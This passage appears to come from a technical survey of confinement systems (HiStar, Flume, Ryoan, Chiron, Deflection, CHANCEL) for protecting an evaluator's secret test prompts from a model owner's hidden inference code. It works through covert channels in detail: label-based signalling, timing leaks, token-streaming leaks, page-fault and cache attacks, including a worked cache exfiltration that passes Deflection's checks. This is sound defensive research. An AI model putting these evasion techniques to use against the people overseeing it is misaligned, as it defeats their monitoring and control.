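The serving stack can then run any number of processes. Each one inherits the taint, so they can exchange messages with each other but cannot reach the network. This avoids a ban on all sockets, which would stop a server like vLLM from working.

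The weights need different treatment from the virus database, which is public. They can have a second category, m, which belongs to the model owner. Labels of this kind go back to Myers and Liskov (1997), whose *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* lets each party release its own secrets without the consent of a central authority. An answer would leave the enclave in three steps:

1. The serving stack produces an answer with the label {e, m}, because it depends on both secrets.
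2. The owner's release program, which has e on its label and owns m, checks that the answer isn't a disguised copy of the weights and removes m. This program can also be secret, because e confines it too.
3. The evaluator's release program, which owns e, removes e and sends the answer to the evaluator in encrypted form.

The evaluator doesn't need to worry about messages hidden in the answers, because it already has the prompts. Likewise, *wrap* can safely show Bob the scanner's output, because he already has the files. Publishing even one bit of that output would be harder to do safely, because, as Zeldovich and colleagues point out, a statement such as "some files are infected" could encode any bit of the user's data. A score sent to the model owner could leak information about the prompts in the same way.

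Zeldovich and colleagues did not know how to close covert timing channels, so the scanner can still leak data through them. *wrap* limits the leak by killing the scanner after a set time, which works well for a 19-second scan but less well for an evaluation that takes hours.

HiStar also saves the whole state of the machine to disk, including running programs, and restores it after a restart. So rebooting wouldn't clear a serving stack that had kept the prompts. The evaluator's program would have to delete the container (HiStar's equivalent of a folder) that holds the stack and everything it created.

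The GPU is a bigger obstacle because HiStar doesn't support GPUs. Its labels cover files, memory, processes and network devices. The kernel could treat the whole GPU as one object with the label {e, m} and clear its memory after the run. But HiStar puts device drivers in the trusted kernel, and a modern GPU driver is far larger than the rest of HiStar. HiStar's labels also apply only within one machine, a limit that Ryoan later addressed by carrying labels between enclaves.

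### Flume: the same idea on ordinary Linux

Most inference software runs on Linux, so an evaluator would prefer labels that work there. *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) describes Flume, a system the team built to provide them. A small addition to the Linux kernel stops a confined process from making most requests directly. The process instead sends them to a separate program, the reference monitor, which carries out each request if the labels allow it. A process with a network connection cannot take on a secret label unless it has the right to remove that label.

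Flume's trusted code is about 21,500 lines, but users also have to trust the whole Linux kernel beneath it. Krohn and colleagues tested Flume on MoinMoin, a wiki with 91,000 lines of Python whose access checks had repeatedly failed. They changed about 1,000 lines and added about 1,000, and the new labels stopped two known bugs from revealing private pages. With Flume, the wiki handled 43% fewer reads and 34% fewer writes per second.

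The monitor would probably slow inference less than it slowed the wiki. Most of the wiki's overhead came from opening and looking up files, at 753 monitored calls per page, whereas a model server opens most of its files at start-up. Messages between processes would also pass through the monitor. Monitoring raised their round-trip time from about 4 to 34 microseconds, which is small next to the milliseconds a large model typically takes to produce a token.

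Compatibility is a harder problem. Confined programs cannot use *fork*, the usual Linux way of starting another process, so some server code would need changing. Flume also treats any communication channel its monitor can't handle as a possible leak, which would probably include a GPU until someone added support for it.

### Tracking variables instead of processes

The theory behind these labels comes from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Denning defined a set of security classes, a relation that specifies which classes' information may flow into which others, and a rule for combining classes. If a program computes a result from a medical record and a financial record, the result belongs to the least restrictive class that covers both. Classes that always combine this way form a mathematical structure called a lattice. In HiStar's simpler notation, combining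 two secrecy labels means taking all the categories on either one.

Denning also dealt with leaks like the one in Sabelfeld and Myers's example, where a public variable reveals a secret bit even if the program never changes the variable. One solution is to give the whole process a single class, so that it can read only from classes that may flow into its own and write only to classes that its own may flow into. Any flow from the secret to the public variable must then pass through the process and obey both rules. HiStar and Flume use this approach, which works on any code because the kernel doesn't need to track what happens inside the process.

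A finer method is to track each variable. *JFlow* (Myers, 1999) extended Java so that a variable's type includes a label. The compiler, which translates the source code into a form the machine can run, checks every assignment against the labels. A variable can leak a secret even by staying unchanged, so the compiler also labels the current position in the program. Inside a branch that depends on a secret, that position is secret, and the compiler rejects any assignment to a public variable. JFlow later developed into the language Jif.

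Myers objected that labelling a whole process taints all the data it handles, which makes many useful programs hard to write. Jif lets one program handle both secret and public data, and it can limit declassification to particular lines of code. Jif does most of its checks before the program runs, so they hardly slow it down.

An evaluator who is not allowed to read the source code cannot directly use a method that checks labels in that code. The JFlow compiler checks the labels, then removes them to produce an ordinary Java program, so someone who receives only that program cannot tell whether it passed the check. An enclave could run the compiler on the secret source, but the owner would first have to rewrite a serving stack of Python, C++ and GPU kernels in a labelled language. According to *Laminar*, a 2009 paper on a system that combines language-level and operating-system checks, language-level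 checks also give no guarantees about files and sockets.

Whole-process labels are therefore the practical choice for secret inference code. They are coarse, but that matters less than in most software because nearly everything a model server computes depends on the prompts. The main drawback is that the code's owner gets no crash reports or performance statistics unless the evaluator's program releases them.

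### How labels can become a covert channel

HiStar makes a process ask for a new category before it reads a secret. In Asbestos, the operating system that inspired HiStar, the kernel adds the category automatically when secret data arrives. Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, show how a malicious program can exploit automatic labels.

Suppose a tainted server process wants to send the bits 01 to an accomplice that has an empty label and can use the network:

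1. The accomplice starts two helper processes, one for each bit, with empty labels.
2. For each 0, the server sends a message to the matching helper. For each 1, it sends nothing. The first helper receives a message, and the kernel taints it.
3. After an agreed time, any helper that has received nothing sends a 1 to the accomplice. The second helper can do this because it is still untainted.
4. The accomplice assumes that the silent helper stood for a 0, and now has 01.

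The secret leaked through the pattern of which labels had changed, even though every message obeyed the flow rule. With n helpers, the attack sends n bits per round, and Krohn and Tromer estimate that it could leak kilobits per second on Asbestos. At 1,000 bits per second, it would take 36 seconds to leak the 45 prompts that would take an hour at ten bits per second.

Explicit requests defeat the attack because each helper must accept or refuse the taint before any message arrives. A helper that accepts can receive the message but can't contact the accomplice, while one that refuses can contact the accomplice but never receives the message. What the accomplice receives therefore does not depend on the secret.

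Labels can also leak information. A program that fails to open a file learns something about the file's label, so another program could send a signal by changing that label. HiStar therefore fixes each object's label at creation, except for running threads, and restricts who can see labels. A program could also use category identifiers to infer how many categories other programs had created, so HiStar encrypts a counter to produce identifiers that look random. Flume drops forbidden messages without telling the sender, because an error would reveal the receiver's label.

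Krohn and Tromer proved that a mathematical model of Flume satisfies a form of noninterference that allows authorised releases. The proof does not cover Flume's actual code, and the model leaves out the processor, cache, memory and disk, so it cannot rule out leaks through any of them.

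## Ryoan: secret services confined inside enclaves

HiStar protects a user's secrets only if the right kernel is running, and whoever controls the machine can replace the kernel. Ryoan, a research system from the University of Texas at Austin, puts the confinement inside an enclave instead, so it can run on a computer owned by the company whose code it confines. Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016) designed it for online services such as genetic screening, tax preparation and translation. The user sends in secret data, the company keeps its program secret, and the user has to trust only Ryoan and the processor.

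Most enclave software protects a trusted program from an untrusted machine. Hunt and colleagues assume that whoever supplies the program and whoever runs the machine may be working together to steal the data. An evaluator faces the same risk when a model owner hosts the test. Hunt and colleagues do not try to guarantee that the program will run.

### Three layers

Ryoan calls each piece of a company's secret code a module, and confines it with three layers:

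1. **Intel's SGX** keeps the host out. SGX is an older kind of enclave than TDX and protects part of a single program's memory instead of a whole virtual machine. The host's operating system cannot read that memory, but code inside the enclave can still write to ordinary memory outside it, where the host can read everything.
2. **Native Client** keeps the module in. Google built this sandbox to run downloaded programs safely in a web browser. It stops the module from reaching outside its own memory and from calling the operating system directly.
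3. **Ryoan's runtime** does the jobs for which a program normally needs the operating system, such as reading files and sending output.

The runtime is necessary because system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, can leak data even when Ryoan encrypts their contents. In slides on the system, Hunt and colleagues give the example of a module that writes 8 bytes to signal a 0 and 16 to signal a 1. The host can count the bytes even though it cannot read them.

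A module that has read a secret therefore cannot make any system calls. Ryoan gives it a file system held only in the enclave's memory and a fixed pool of memory. The module can open files it loaded earlier and create temporary ones. Everything has to fit in memory, because fetching part of a database from disk would be visible to the host.

With Ryoan, the user also doesn't have to judge the secret code by its hash, which wouldn't show what the code does. The processor attests Ryoan, whose code the user can audit, and Ryoan checks that the company signed the secret module. The company can update the module without asking for a new review.

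### How Native Client checks a program

Native Client relies on software fault isolation, which confines a program by checking or rewriting its instructions. According to *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025), Wahbe and colleagues proposed the first such scheme in 1993. Their scheme adds a check before any write or jump that might leave the program's own part of memory.

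Intel's processors make this harder because their instructions vary in length. If a program jumps into the middle of a harmless instruction, the processor reads the remaining bytes as a different instruction, which might call the operating system. A checker that reads the program from start to finish would miss it. Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009), in *Native Client*, solve this by accepting only programs that follow a strict format:

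- The program consists of 32-byte blocks, and no instruction may cross from one block into the next.
- If the program works out a jump's destination while running, it must first set the last five bits of the address to zero. The jump then always lands at the start of a block, because 32 is 2⁵.
- Every other jump must lead to an instruction that the checker has already read.
- The program may not contain instructions that call the operating system, and it cannot change its own code after loading.

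The checker reads the whole program before it runs and rejects it if it breaks a rule. The checker's original version had fewer than 600 C statements. The company has to use a special compiler to produce a program that follows the rules, but the user doesn't have to trust the compiler, because the checker examines the finished program. This approach suits secret code because the evaluator can read the checker, which examines the code inside the enclave.

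Ryoan uses the version for 64-bit Intel processors, which Sehr, Muth and colleagues describe in *Adapting Software Fault Isolation to Contemporary CPU Architectures*. Each program gets 4 GB of memory with large unusable zones on either side. Before most writes, the program keeps only the lower 32 bits of the address and adds them to the starting address of its region. Because 32 bits can only address 4 GB, the write lands inside the region or in an unusable zone, where it fails. The paper reports an average slowdown of less than 7%.

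That 64-bit design restricted writes and jumps but not reads, since browsers kept secrets such as cookies in a separate process. Reads matter more in an enclave, because a module that reads from ordinary memory can signal to the host through the addresses it chooses. Hunt and colleagues state that the sandbox confines all of a module's memory accesses to the module's own region. An evaluator reviewing Ryoan should confirm that the checker enforces this for reads too.

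Ryoan adds its own rules that modules may not contain SGX instructions or generate new code while running. The ban on new code would affect inference software that compiles parts of a model when it starts.

### One request from start to finish

One of Ryoan's test programs was ClamAV, the virus scanner that HiStar also confined. An email passes through it as follows:

1. **Creation.** Ryoan checks the module's instructions and signature.
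2. **Initialisation.** The module has read no secrets yet, so it may use the network and the disk. ClamAV loads its virus database, which takes about 25 seconds. An inference server would load its weights at this point.
3. **Waiting.** The module reports that it is ready, and Ryoan saves a copy of its memory.
4. **Reading.** Ryoan reads the whole email into the enclave and then gives it to the module, which loses access to the network and the disk.
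5. **Processing.** ClamAV unpacks the attachments into temporary files in memory and scans them. This takes about 0.12 seconds.
6. **Output.** Ryoan pads the result or cuts it to a length set in advance, encrypts it and sends it on.
7. **Reset.** Ryoan deletes the temporary files and restores every part of memory that the module changed. This takes less than 10 milliseconds, so the next email doesn't have to wait 25 seconds for a fresh start.

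The reset enforces Lampson's rule that a confined program must be memoryless. Without it, a module could store one customer's email and return it when the company, posing as another customer, sent a request. On a GPU server, a reset would also have to clear the GPU's memory.

The module also processes each input only once. It can leak information through how long it takes to process an email, so processing the same email again would let it leak more. A hostile host might try to cause this by replaying a recorded message. Ryoan prevents such replays by setting up a new encrypted connection whenever one breaks. The host can pause an enclave but cannot return its memory to an earlier state.

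Several modules can work on the same request, but only along a route that the user has approved and that contains no cycles. If module A could send data to module B and receive it back, A could process the same secret again on every round. A server like vLLM, whose processes send messages to each other in both directions, would therefore have to run inside a single module with 4 GB of memory. The weights of a model with seven billion parameters would not fit, since they take up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter.

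Output padding stops a module from sending signals through the length of its answer. The approved plan sets the output's size using only the input's size. For an input of n bytes, a virus scanner might output n bytes plus one bit, and a translator 2n bytes. A language model can give a long answer to a short prompt, so an evaluation might use a constant length instead. Padding 1,000 answers to 16 KB each would produce only 16 MB of traffic.

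### Tags: the 23andMe and Amazon example

Ryoan also handles services that combine secret code from several companies. It attaches tags to data and applies the same flow rule as HiStar, but each module can add or remove only the tag of the company that signed the module.

Hunt and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical service from 23andMe, a genetic testing company. The service uses an Amazon classifier to predict a customer's risk of disease. 23andMe wants to hide how it turns genetic data into the health features that the classifier takes as input.

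| Step | Tags on the data afterwards |
|---|---|
| Alice sends her genetic data and medical history | Alice |
| 23andMe's first module produces the list of features and adds its tag | Alice, 23andMe |
| Amazon's module makes a prediction and removes any tag of its own | Alice, 23andMe |
| 23andMe's second module checks that the result doesn't reveal its method and removes its tag | Alice |
| Ryoan sends the result to Alice over an encrypted connection and removes her tag | none |

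Amazon's module cannot send the features to anyone, including Alice, because it cannot remove 23andMe's tag. All three modules are confined once they receive data with Alice's tag. A module that carries only its own company's tag can use the network freely, so Ryoan does not protect a company from mistakes in its own code. The same arrangement would suit a model owner that runs its weights on another company's proprietary inference engine.

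Ryoan adds tags automatically when a module reads tagged data. In Asbestos, automatic labels let a program send a secret by messaging some helpers and not others. That attack doesn't carry over directly, because Ryoan sends a padded message along every approved link whatever the module does. A module can still delay the message, so the remaining signal is its timing.

### What confinement cost

Hunt and colleagues ran four applications on a laptop and compared them with the same programs on ordinary Linux:

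| Application | Test input | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 12 images | 27% |
| Email filtering for spam and viruses | 250 emails, 30% with attachments | 48% |
| French to English translation | 30 short paragraphs | 91% |
| Health analysis | 20,000 customer records of 1.4 KB | 419% |

The health analysis took more than five times as long as on Linux because it needs only about a millisecond of computing per record. The sandbox and encryption alone doubled its running time, and most of the remaining slowdown comes from resets and the estimated overhead of SGX. Recognising an image takes about two seconds, so the fixed overhead matters much less. A language model also takes seconds to answer, so its slowdown should be closer to that of image recognition.

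These figures are partly estimates, because Ryoan needed instructions from a second version of SGX that no processor yet supported. Hunt and colleagues assumed that each instruction would take a tenth as long as entering and leaving the enclave. If each took as long as entering and leaving, the email application's running time would rise by another 25%.

### How many bits the clock can leak

A confined module can still send a signal by choosing when to finish. Hunt and colleagues suggest making every request take the same time, or letting the module finish only at one of a few preset times. Their prototype does neither and only limits the module to one such signal per request.

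We can work out the largest possible leak by counting. Suppose that Ryoan releases the output at one of n times, all fixed before the module reads the input. The module's best strategy is to sort the possible inputs into n groups and finish at the time that stands for the right group. The host then learns which of n groups the input belongs to, so

leak per request ≤ log₂(n) bits

With m requests, the host sees one of nᵐ possible sequences of finishing times, so

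total leak ≤ log₂(nᵐ) = m × log₂(n) bits

If an evaluator sends 1,000 prompts as separate requests and allows eight finishing times, each request can leak 3 bits and the whole test 3,000. That is about 375 characters of text, fewer than four 100-character prompts. But the owner may already have a list of likely questions, perhaps from published benchmarks. Identifying one prompt in a list of 1,024 takes 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so 3,000 bits can identify 300 prompts. If the owner only wants to know which of the 1,024 candidates appear anywhere in the test, one bit per candidate is enough, or 1,024 bits in all.

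To leak this efficiently, the module has to remember earlier prompts so that it can use several requests to describe one of them. A reset after each request prevents that. The module can then send only 3 bits about the current prompt, which narrows the list from 1,024 candidates to 128.

Repeating prompts weakens this protection. Evaluators often ask the same question many times to measure how often a model gives a harmful answer. If the code can tell the repeats apart, for example by a numbered random seed, four repeats are enough to identify the prompt, because the code can send a different part of the 10-bit number each time. Ryoan lets the user deny a module random numbers, but language models normally need them to produce varied answers. Hunt and colleagues warn that code with access to randomness could eventually leak an entire input if the user keeps repeating it.

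The table compares four ways to run the test. For the first row, suppose the host can measure time to the nearest millisecond and the code can delay each answer by up to a minute. The host could then distinguish 60,000 finishing times.

| Arrangement | Largest leak through finishing times |
|---|---|
| 1,000 requests, no restriction on finishing times | about 15,900 bits |
| 1,000 requests, eight permitted times | 3,000 bits |
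| The whole test as one request, eight permitted times | 3 bits |
| The whole test as one request, one fixed time | 0 bits |

Without restrictions, each request can leak nearly 16 bits, enough to identify its prompt from the list. Sending the whole test as one encrypted file is much safer because an observer sees only one finishing time. The module can still choose its 3 bits after reading every prompt, so it might reveal, for example, whether the test covers a particular subject.

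Fixing the running time removes even that leak. If a test usually takes two hours, the evaluator could set the time at three and pay for an idle hour. If the code has not finished by then, the evaluator receives incomplete answers, but the host sees nothing unusual. Hunt and colleagues left this feature for future work, partly because an enclave cannot easily control its own timing when the operating system may be hostile. These limits cover only finishing times, so any score the owner receives leaks additional bits.

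### Streaming and conversations

Chat services usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Ryoan doesn't allow this, because the timing of each token could leak information to the host. If an answer has T tokens and each can follow the last after one of n permitted gaps, there are nᵀ possible timing patterns, which can leak up to T × log₂(n) bits.

With eight permitted gaps between tokens, a 500-token answer could leak 1,500 bits, enough to encode a 100-character prompt nearly twice. A test of 1,000 prompts could leak 1.5 million bits. Even if each token could only be early or late, one answer could leak 500 bits. The number of tokens could also leak about 9 bits if an answer can have any length up to 500.

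Trusted code could close this channel by releasing tokens at a steady pace and sending encrypted dummy tokens when the model has nothing ready. But every answer would then have to look as slow and as long as the worst case. For example, if a model usually takes 20 milliseconds per token but sometimes takes 50, and answers average 500 tokens with a limit of 2,000, padding would lengthen an average answer from 10 seconds to 100. The GPU could work on other prompts from the same test in the meantime, so padding would waste less computing time than the delay suggests.

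An evaluator with a fixed list of questions has little reason to stream the answers. Confinement is harder when the model holds a conversation or uses tools, because the evaluator's next message depends on the model's last one. If each reply can be released at any of eight permitted times, its timing can leak up to 3 bits, so a conversation of 20 turns could leak up to 60. The model also needs the earlier turns to understand the latest one, so the module must either remember them or read them again. Ryoan forbids the module to remember them, and its rules are meant to prevent the module from reading the same secret twice.

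### Chiron: secret machine-learning code

*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) applies Ryoan's design to machine learning. It is meant for a customer who has data but no expertise, and a company that trains models for such customers without revealing its methods. The company's code reads the data, designs a model and trains it, all inside SGX enclaves.

The ban on generating new code was an obstacle for Chiron because Theano, a public machine-learning library of the time, runs fast by writing and compiling new code for each model. Chiron therefore runs the company's secret code in the sandbox, where it produces a description of the model. Theano runs in the same enclave but outside the sandbox, and turns the description into code. Both parties have to trust Theano, but anyone can read its source code.

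This resembles the argument for PySyft's allow-list, in which the owner's secret lies in how it arranges public functions. But Chiron puts a barrier around the secret code, so the customer doesn't have to rely on an inspection of every function it calls. The approach could work for an inference server if a public compiler could produce all its GPU kernels. It wouldn't help an owner whose secret is a handwritten GPU kernel.

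Chiron also changes Ryoan's rule of one output per input. Several enclaves train copies of the model on different parts of the data and regularly exchange what they have learned through a central enclave. The host can see these exchanges, so they happen at a fixed rate with fixed-size messages, whether or not a copy has finished its latest step.

The fixed rate made the models less accurate, because the copies sometimes worked with outdated numbers. With eight enclaves on one machine, accuracy on a standard image test fell from 88.3% to 81.1% when the interval between exchanges equaled the average length of a training step. Exchanging three times as often raised accuracy to 86.7% but tripled the network traffic. A streamed answer would not lose accuracy in this way, because delaying a token does not change it.

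Chiron can also answer queries with the trained model. Any secret code the company uses to prepare queries runs in a Ryoan sandbox, and answers are padded to a fixed size. Running 100,000 images through a trained model took less than 1% longer than without Chiron.

The company's code can still leak information through timing, because it can choose how many rounds of training to run and the host can infer that number from the total time. Hunt and colleagues estimate that this and similar channels could leak dozens of bits, and the prototype does not prevent these leaks. Chiron also cannot use GPUs, because GPUs had no enclaves in 2018.

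### Channels through the hardware

The limit of log₂(n) bits assumes that the host learns nothing while the module is running. Hunt and colleagues list four ways in which Intel's processors broke that assumption in 2016, and say that each one undermines Ryoan's goals:

- **Page faults.** The operating system manages memory in 4 KB pages. It can make the enclave stop whenever it touches a chosen page, and so record which pages it uses. Other researchers had already used this to reconstruct words and images.
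- **Cache timing.** Programs on the same processor core share a cache, a small store of recently used data. One program can tell what another is doing from changes in its own speed.
- **The memory bus.** SGX encrypts data on its way to the memory chips but not the addresses, so someone with physical access can see which locations the enclave uses.
- **Performance counters.** The processor counts events such as cache misses, and some of these counters keep running while an enclave works.

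A module that signals by choosing which memory page to access can send data quickly. Hunt and colleagues measured about 3 microseconds for an enclave to stop and resume. If the module sent one bit every 10 microseconds, it could send 100,000 bits a second, or 1,000 prompts of 100 characters in eight seconds. Padding the finishing time would not prevent this.

Ryoan's limit on leaks therefore gives little protection when a hostile model owner hosts the machine, but more when the host is a third party that the evaluator trusts. Even then, the cache channel remains if the owner can run another program on the same processor, though some kernels, such as seL4, include defences against it.

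### Native Client and SGX since 2016

Ryoan relies on Native Client, a sandbox that is no longer maintained. Google announced in 2017 that it would drop Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, a portable format for running programs safely. According to ChromeOS release notes (2025), the last support ended in April 2026, for schools and businesses that had asked for an extension.

Intel has dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop processors but kept it in server processors. The 2026 Gemini tests used TDX instead, where system calls go to the enclave's own operating system rather than straight to the host. But the attacks on ANSSI's list show that a newer kind of enclave does not by itself close the hardware channels.

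Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) is a successor to Native Client that also uses software fault isolation. Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues describe it in a proposal to the developers of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. LFI slows standard test programs by about 7% when it restricts both reads and writes, and by about 2% on ARM processors when it restricts only writes and jumps. An evaluator would need the slower version, because the faster one does not keep data secret. Yedidia (2026), in *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, reported that LFI was being added to LLVM and that there were plans to use it in Android's media software.

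LFI's checker for ARM processors is simple enough to prove correct. It has a list of permitted instructions and accepts any program that uses only those, in any order. In *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) used a computer to go through all 2³² possible instruction codes and prove that no instruction the checker accepts can reach outside the program's 4 GB region or break the conditions that keep the next instruction safe. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two memory layouts and found no bugs in the checker. Earlier versions had bugs because some permitted instructions changed registers in ways the designers had not expected.

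The proof does not cover LFI's runtime, which loads the program and handles its requests. If someone rebuilt Ryoan on LFI, the runtime would also have to do the padding, tagging and resets, so an evaluator would still have to review that code by other means.

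## Deflection: checking a secret program inside the enclave

Ryoan puts a whole runtime between the secret program and the outside world, and the evaluator has to trust all of it. Deflection is meant to do the same job with much less trusted code. Liu, Wang and colleagues designed it, in *Practical and Efficient in-Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance*, for companies that process customers' data with programs they will not publish, including those that run neural networks as a service. The company encrypts its compiled program and sends it into an SGX enclave. A small public program there checks it against a list of privacy rules and runs it only if it passes. The evaluator can read and attest the public program, but learns only the secret program's hash and that it passed.

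The allow-list in the Gemini tests covered calls to named functions, which left a gap for proprietary functions. Deflection checks machine instructions, so a proprietary function has to pass the same check as the rest of the program.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea goes back to Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), which proposed a way to safely run a program from an untrusted source. The method works because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The program's recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which memory the program may read. The producer has to prove that the program obeys the policy and send the proof with it. The recipient checks the proof once and can then run the program at full speed, as often as necessary.

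To tie the proof to the program, the recipient builds a logical formula from the program's instructions. Each instruction that reads memory adds the condition that the program is allowed to read that address. For each loop, the producer supplies a statement that stays true on every pass. If the formula is true, the program is safe, and the producer must prove exactly this formula. Tampering with the program changes the formula, so the old proof normally no longer fits. If it still fits, the altered program is also safe. The recipient doesn't have to trust the producer, the compiler or a signature.

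Liu and colleagues judged full proofs impractical inside an enclave. The proof for a large program can be much bigger than the program, and the software that builds the formula is complicated enough to have bugs. Deflection's compiler instead inserts short checks that run whenever the program is about to do something risky, as in software fault isolation. The verifier only has to confirm that every check is there. Unlike Necula's method, this slows the program down.

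### From the owner's compiler to a running program

1. **Agreement.** The evaluator and the model owner read the source of the public program and agree to use it. Each attests it and opens an encrypted connection to it.
2. **Compilation.** The owner compiles the secret program with a modified version of LLVM, which inserts the checks. It also packs all the libraries into the same file and lists every place that the program may jump to when it works out a destination while running.
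3. **Loading.** The public program decrypts the file inside the enclave and places it in memory. It converts the list of destinations into real addresses.
4. **Disassembly.** The verifier turns the bytes back into instructions. It starts where the program starts and follows every path. At a jump with a computed destination, it continues from the addresses on the list.
5. **Verification.** The verifier confirms that the right check accompanies every memory write, computed jump, function return and change to the stack pointer (the register that marks where the program keeps its temporary data). It also confirms that no jump leads into the middle of a check.
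6. **Running.** The public program fills in the real memory limits in the checks and starts the secret program. The evaluator can now send the prompts.

Native Client's checker requires computed jumps to land on 32-byte boundaries, whereas Deflection makes the program look up each destination on the list. In both systems, the program cannot reach an instruction that the checker hasn't read, and the evaluator doesn't have to trust the compiler.

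### One write that passes and two that fail

Suppose the hidden code wants to store a number from the register rcx at the address rdx + 16. In simplified form, the compiler produces this:

```
save rax and rbx
rax = rdx + 16
stop if rax is above UPPER
stop if rax is below LOWER
restore rax and rbx
memory[rdx + 16] = rcx
```

The public program replaces the placeholders UPPER and LOWER with the limits of the enclave's memory. If the address is in ordinary memory, which the host could read, the program stops before it writes anything.

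If the owner leaves out the first five lines, the verifier rejects the program as soon as it reaches the unguarded write. The verifier can be so simple because it does not try to work out where rdx points, but this means it also rejects harmless unguarded writes.

The owner might instead keep all six lines and add an instruction elsewhere that jumps straight to the last one. The verifier also catches this, because it compares the destination of every jump with the position of every check.

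A failed check can still leak information, because the host sees when the program stops. Hidden code that deliberately fails a check at one of n moments can signal up to log₂(n) bits, the same limit as for Ryoan's finishing times. The evaluator would at least notice that the answers had stopped.

### The seven policies

| Policy | Rule for the secret program | Attack it answers |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | It may communicate only through a few approved functions, which encrypt messages and pad them to a fixed length | Sending prompts out in plain text, or signalling through the length of messages |
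| P1 | It may not write outside the enclave | Copying prompts into ordinary memory |
| P2 | Its stack pointer must stay inside the enclave | Pointing the stack at ordinary memory, so that routine saving of registers leaks their contents |
| P3 | It may not write to the enclave's security-critical data | Tampering with the data that the protections depend on |
| P4 | It may not change its own code or load more | Passing the check, then replacing the code |
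| P5 | It may jump only to listed places and must return to where it was called from | Skipping a check by jumping past it |
| P6 | It must stop after too many interruptions | Letting the host track its memory use by interrupting it again and again |

The public program enforces P0, and the compiler's checks enforce the other six. P0 can also limit how many bits the owner receives. Liu and colleagues suggest a limit of 8, enough for a score with 256 possible values.

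For P6, the program writes a marker in the part of the enclave's memory where the processor saves its registers when the host interrupts the enclave. Checks throughout the program test whether the marker has been overwritten, which means that an interruption has occurred. The threshold for the number of interruptions has to allow for ordinary ones, so the evaluator would set it by running the program on a machine that is not under attack.

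None of the seven policies restricts reads, although the paper's introduction mentions loads among the operations to guard. Hostile code can therefore leak a prompt through the processor's cache. Suppose the owner sets aside 51,200 bytes of ordinary memory, which is 64 bytes for each bit of a 100-character prompt. The hidden code reads the matching 64 bytes for every 1 and skips them for every 0. Each read brings those bytes into the cache, so another program on the host can time its own reads to find out which blocks the enclave read. The hidden code violates none of the policies because it writes nothing outside the enclave and needs no interruptions.

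Liu and colleagues state that P0 to P5 are "sound and complete in preventing explicit information leaks". This seems reasonable for direct copying, if the verifier has no bugs. But they rely on earlier proofs about similar policies and have not proved their verifier correct, whereas Sotoudeh and Yedidia did this for LFI's checker. Liu and colleagues also leave attacks on the processor's largest cache, which do not need interruptions, to future research. Their design could include a policy to limit leaks through running time, but the prototype doesn't have one.

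### Size and speed

The loader has fewer than 600 lines of code and the verifier fewer than 700. The evaluator also has to trust the software they depend on, including a 9,100-line disassembler cut down from the open-source project Capstone and a 33,000-line C library. Liu and colleagues count about 66,600 lines in total, against nearly 1.6 million for Ryoan. The disassembler deserves the most attention, because if it misreads an instruction, the verifier may approve code it hasn't checked.

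Liu and colleagues measured the performance overhead with nBench, a set of ten small programs that mostly test the processor and memory. The last column gives results for CHANCEL, a similar system described below. The two teams used different processors, and the CHANCEL team ran nBench outside an enclave, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| nBench program | Deflection, P1–P5 | Deflection, P1–P6 | CHANCEL |
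|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting numbers | 6.8% | 12.0% | 17.1% |
| Sorting text | 12.4% | 18.4% | 22.8% |
| Manipulating bits | 15.5% | 17.9% | 24.9% |
| Emulating floating-point arithmetic | 0.3% | 5.4% | 16.3% |
| Fourier series | 2.9% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Assigning tasks | 25.0% | 39.8% | 3.4% |
| Encryption | 3.1% | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Compression | 18.1% | 21.3% | 23.4% |
| Small neural network | 20.2% | 23.1% | 12.5% |
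| Solving linear equations | 9.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% |

On average, Deflection slows programs by about 10% without P6 and 20% with it. The task-assignment program slows down the most because it makes many computed jumps and accesses memory often.

Larger programs gave similar results. Aligning two genetic sequences took about 22% longer under P1 to P5 once the input passed 500 bytes, and a neural network for credit scoring took about 15% longer on 1,000 and 10,000 records. A web server took 14% longer to respond on average with all the policies on, though its delays grew sharply beyond 150 simultaneous connections. A GPU inference server would probably slow down less, since the inserted checks affect only CPU work.

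### CHANCEL: one secret program, several clients

Deflection's checks assume that the program does one thing at a time, but a server usually runs several threads, which run in parallel and share memory. When a function returns, Deflection compares the return address with a protected copy. Another thread could change the address between the comparison and the jump. Liu and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest keeping the data for such checks in registers, which threads do not share.

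*CHANCEL*, also published in 2021, by Ahmad, Kim and colleagues, was designed to let one copy of a secret program serve several clients in one SGX enclave without passing one client's data to another. As in Deflection, the owner uses a special compiler, and a public program in the enclave checks the compiled program.

Each thread serves one client at a time and has a private memory region, normally 1 GB. All threads can read a shared region, where a model's weights would go. The program fills this region before any client's data arrives. After a client leaves, CHANCEL wipes the thread's private region and restores what the program initially put there.

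CHANCEL guards writes by trimming the address, as 64-bit Native Client does, but it trims to 30 bits because each thread's region is 1 GB. A hostile write therefore lands in the thread's own memory and the program keeps running, so the host gets no signal. CHANCEL also guards reads, which closes the route through ordinary memory that Deflection's policies leave open.

The main gain from CHANCEL is that clients share one copy of the data. Ahmad and colleagues tested it with four clients running OSSEC, a program that inspects network traffic, and a 72 MB dictionary of virus signatures. OSSEC took 92 ms without protection, 101 ms under CHANCEL and 651 ms when each client had a separate enclave with its own copy. Separate enclaves were slower largely because the test machine had only 128 MB of protected memory and had to keep moving data in and out. Newer servers have far more, but keeping several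 copies of a large model's weights would still be wasteful.

An evaluator could also open a new connection for each prompt, which would stop the hidden code from retaining earlier ones. This conflicts with how inference servers achieve their speed. vLLM processes prompts from many users in the same GPU step, so one thread handles many clients' data at once, which CHANCEL forbids.

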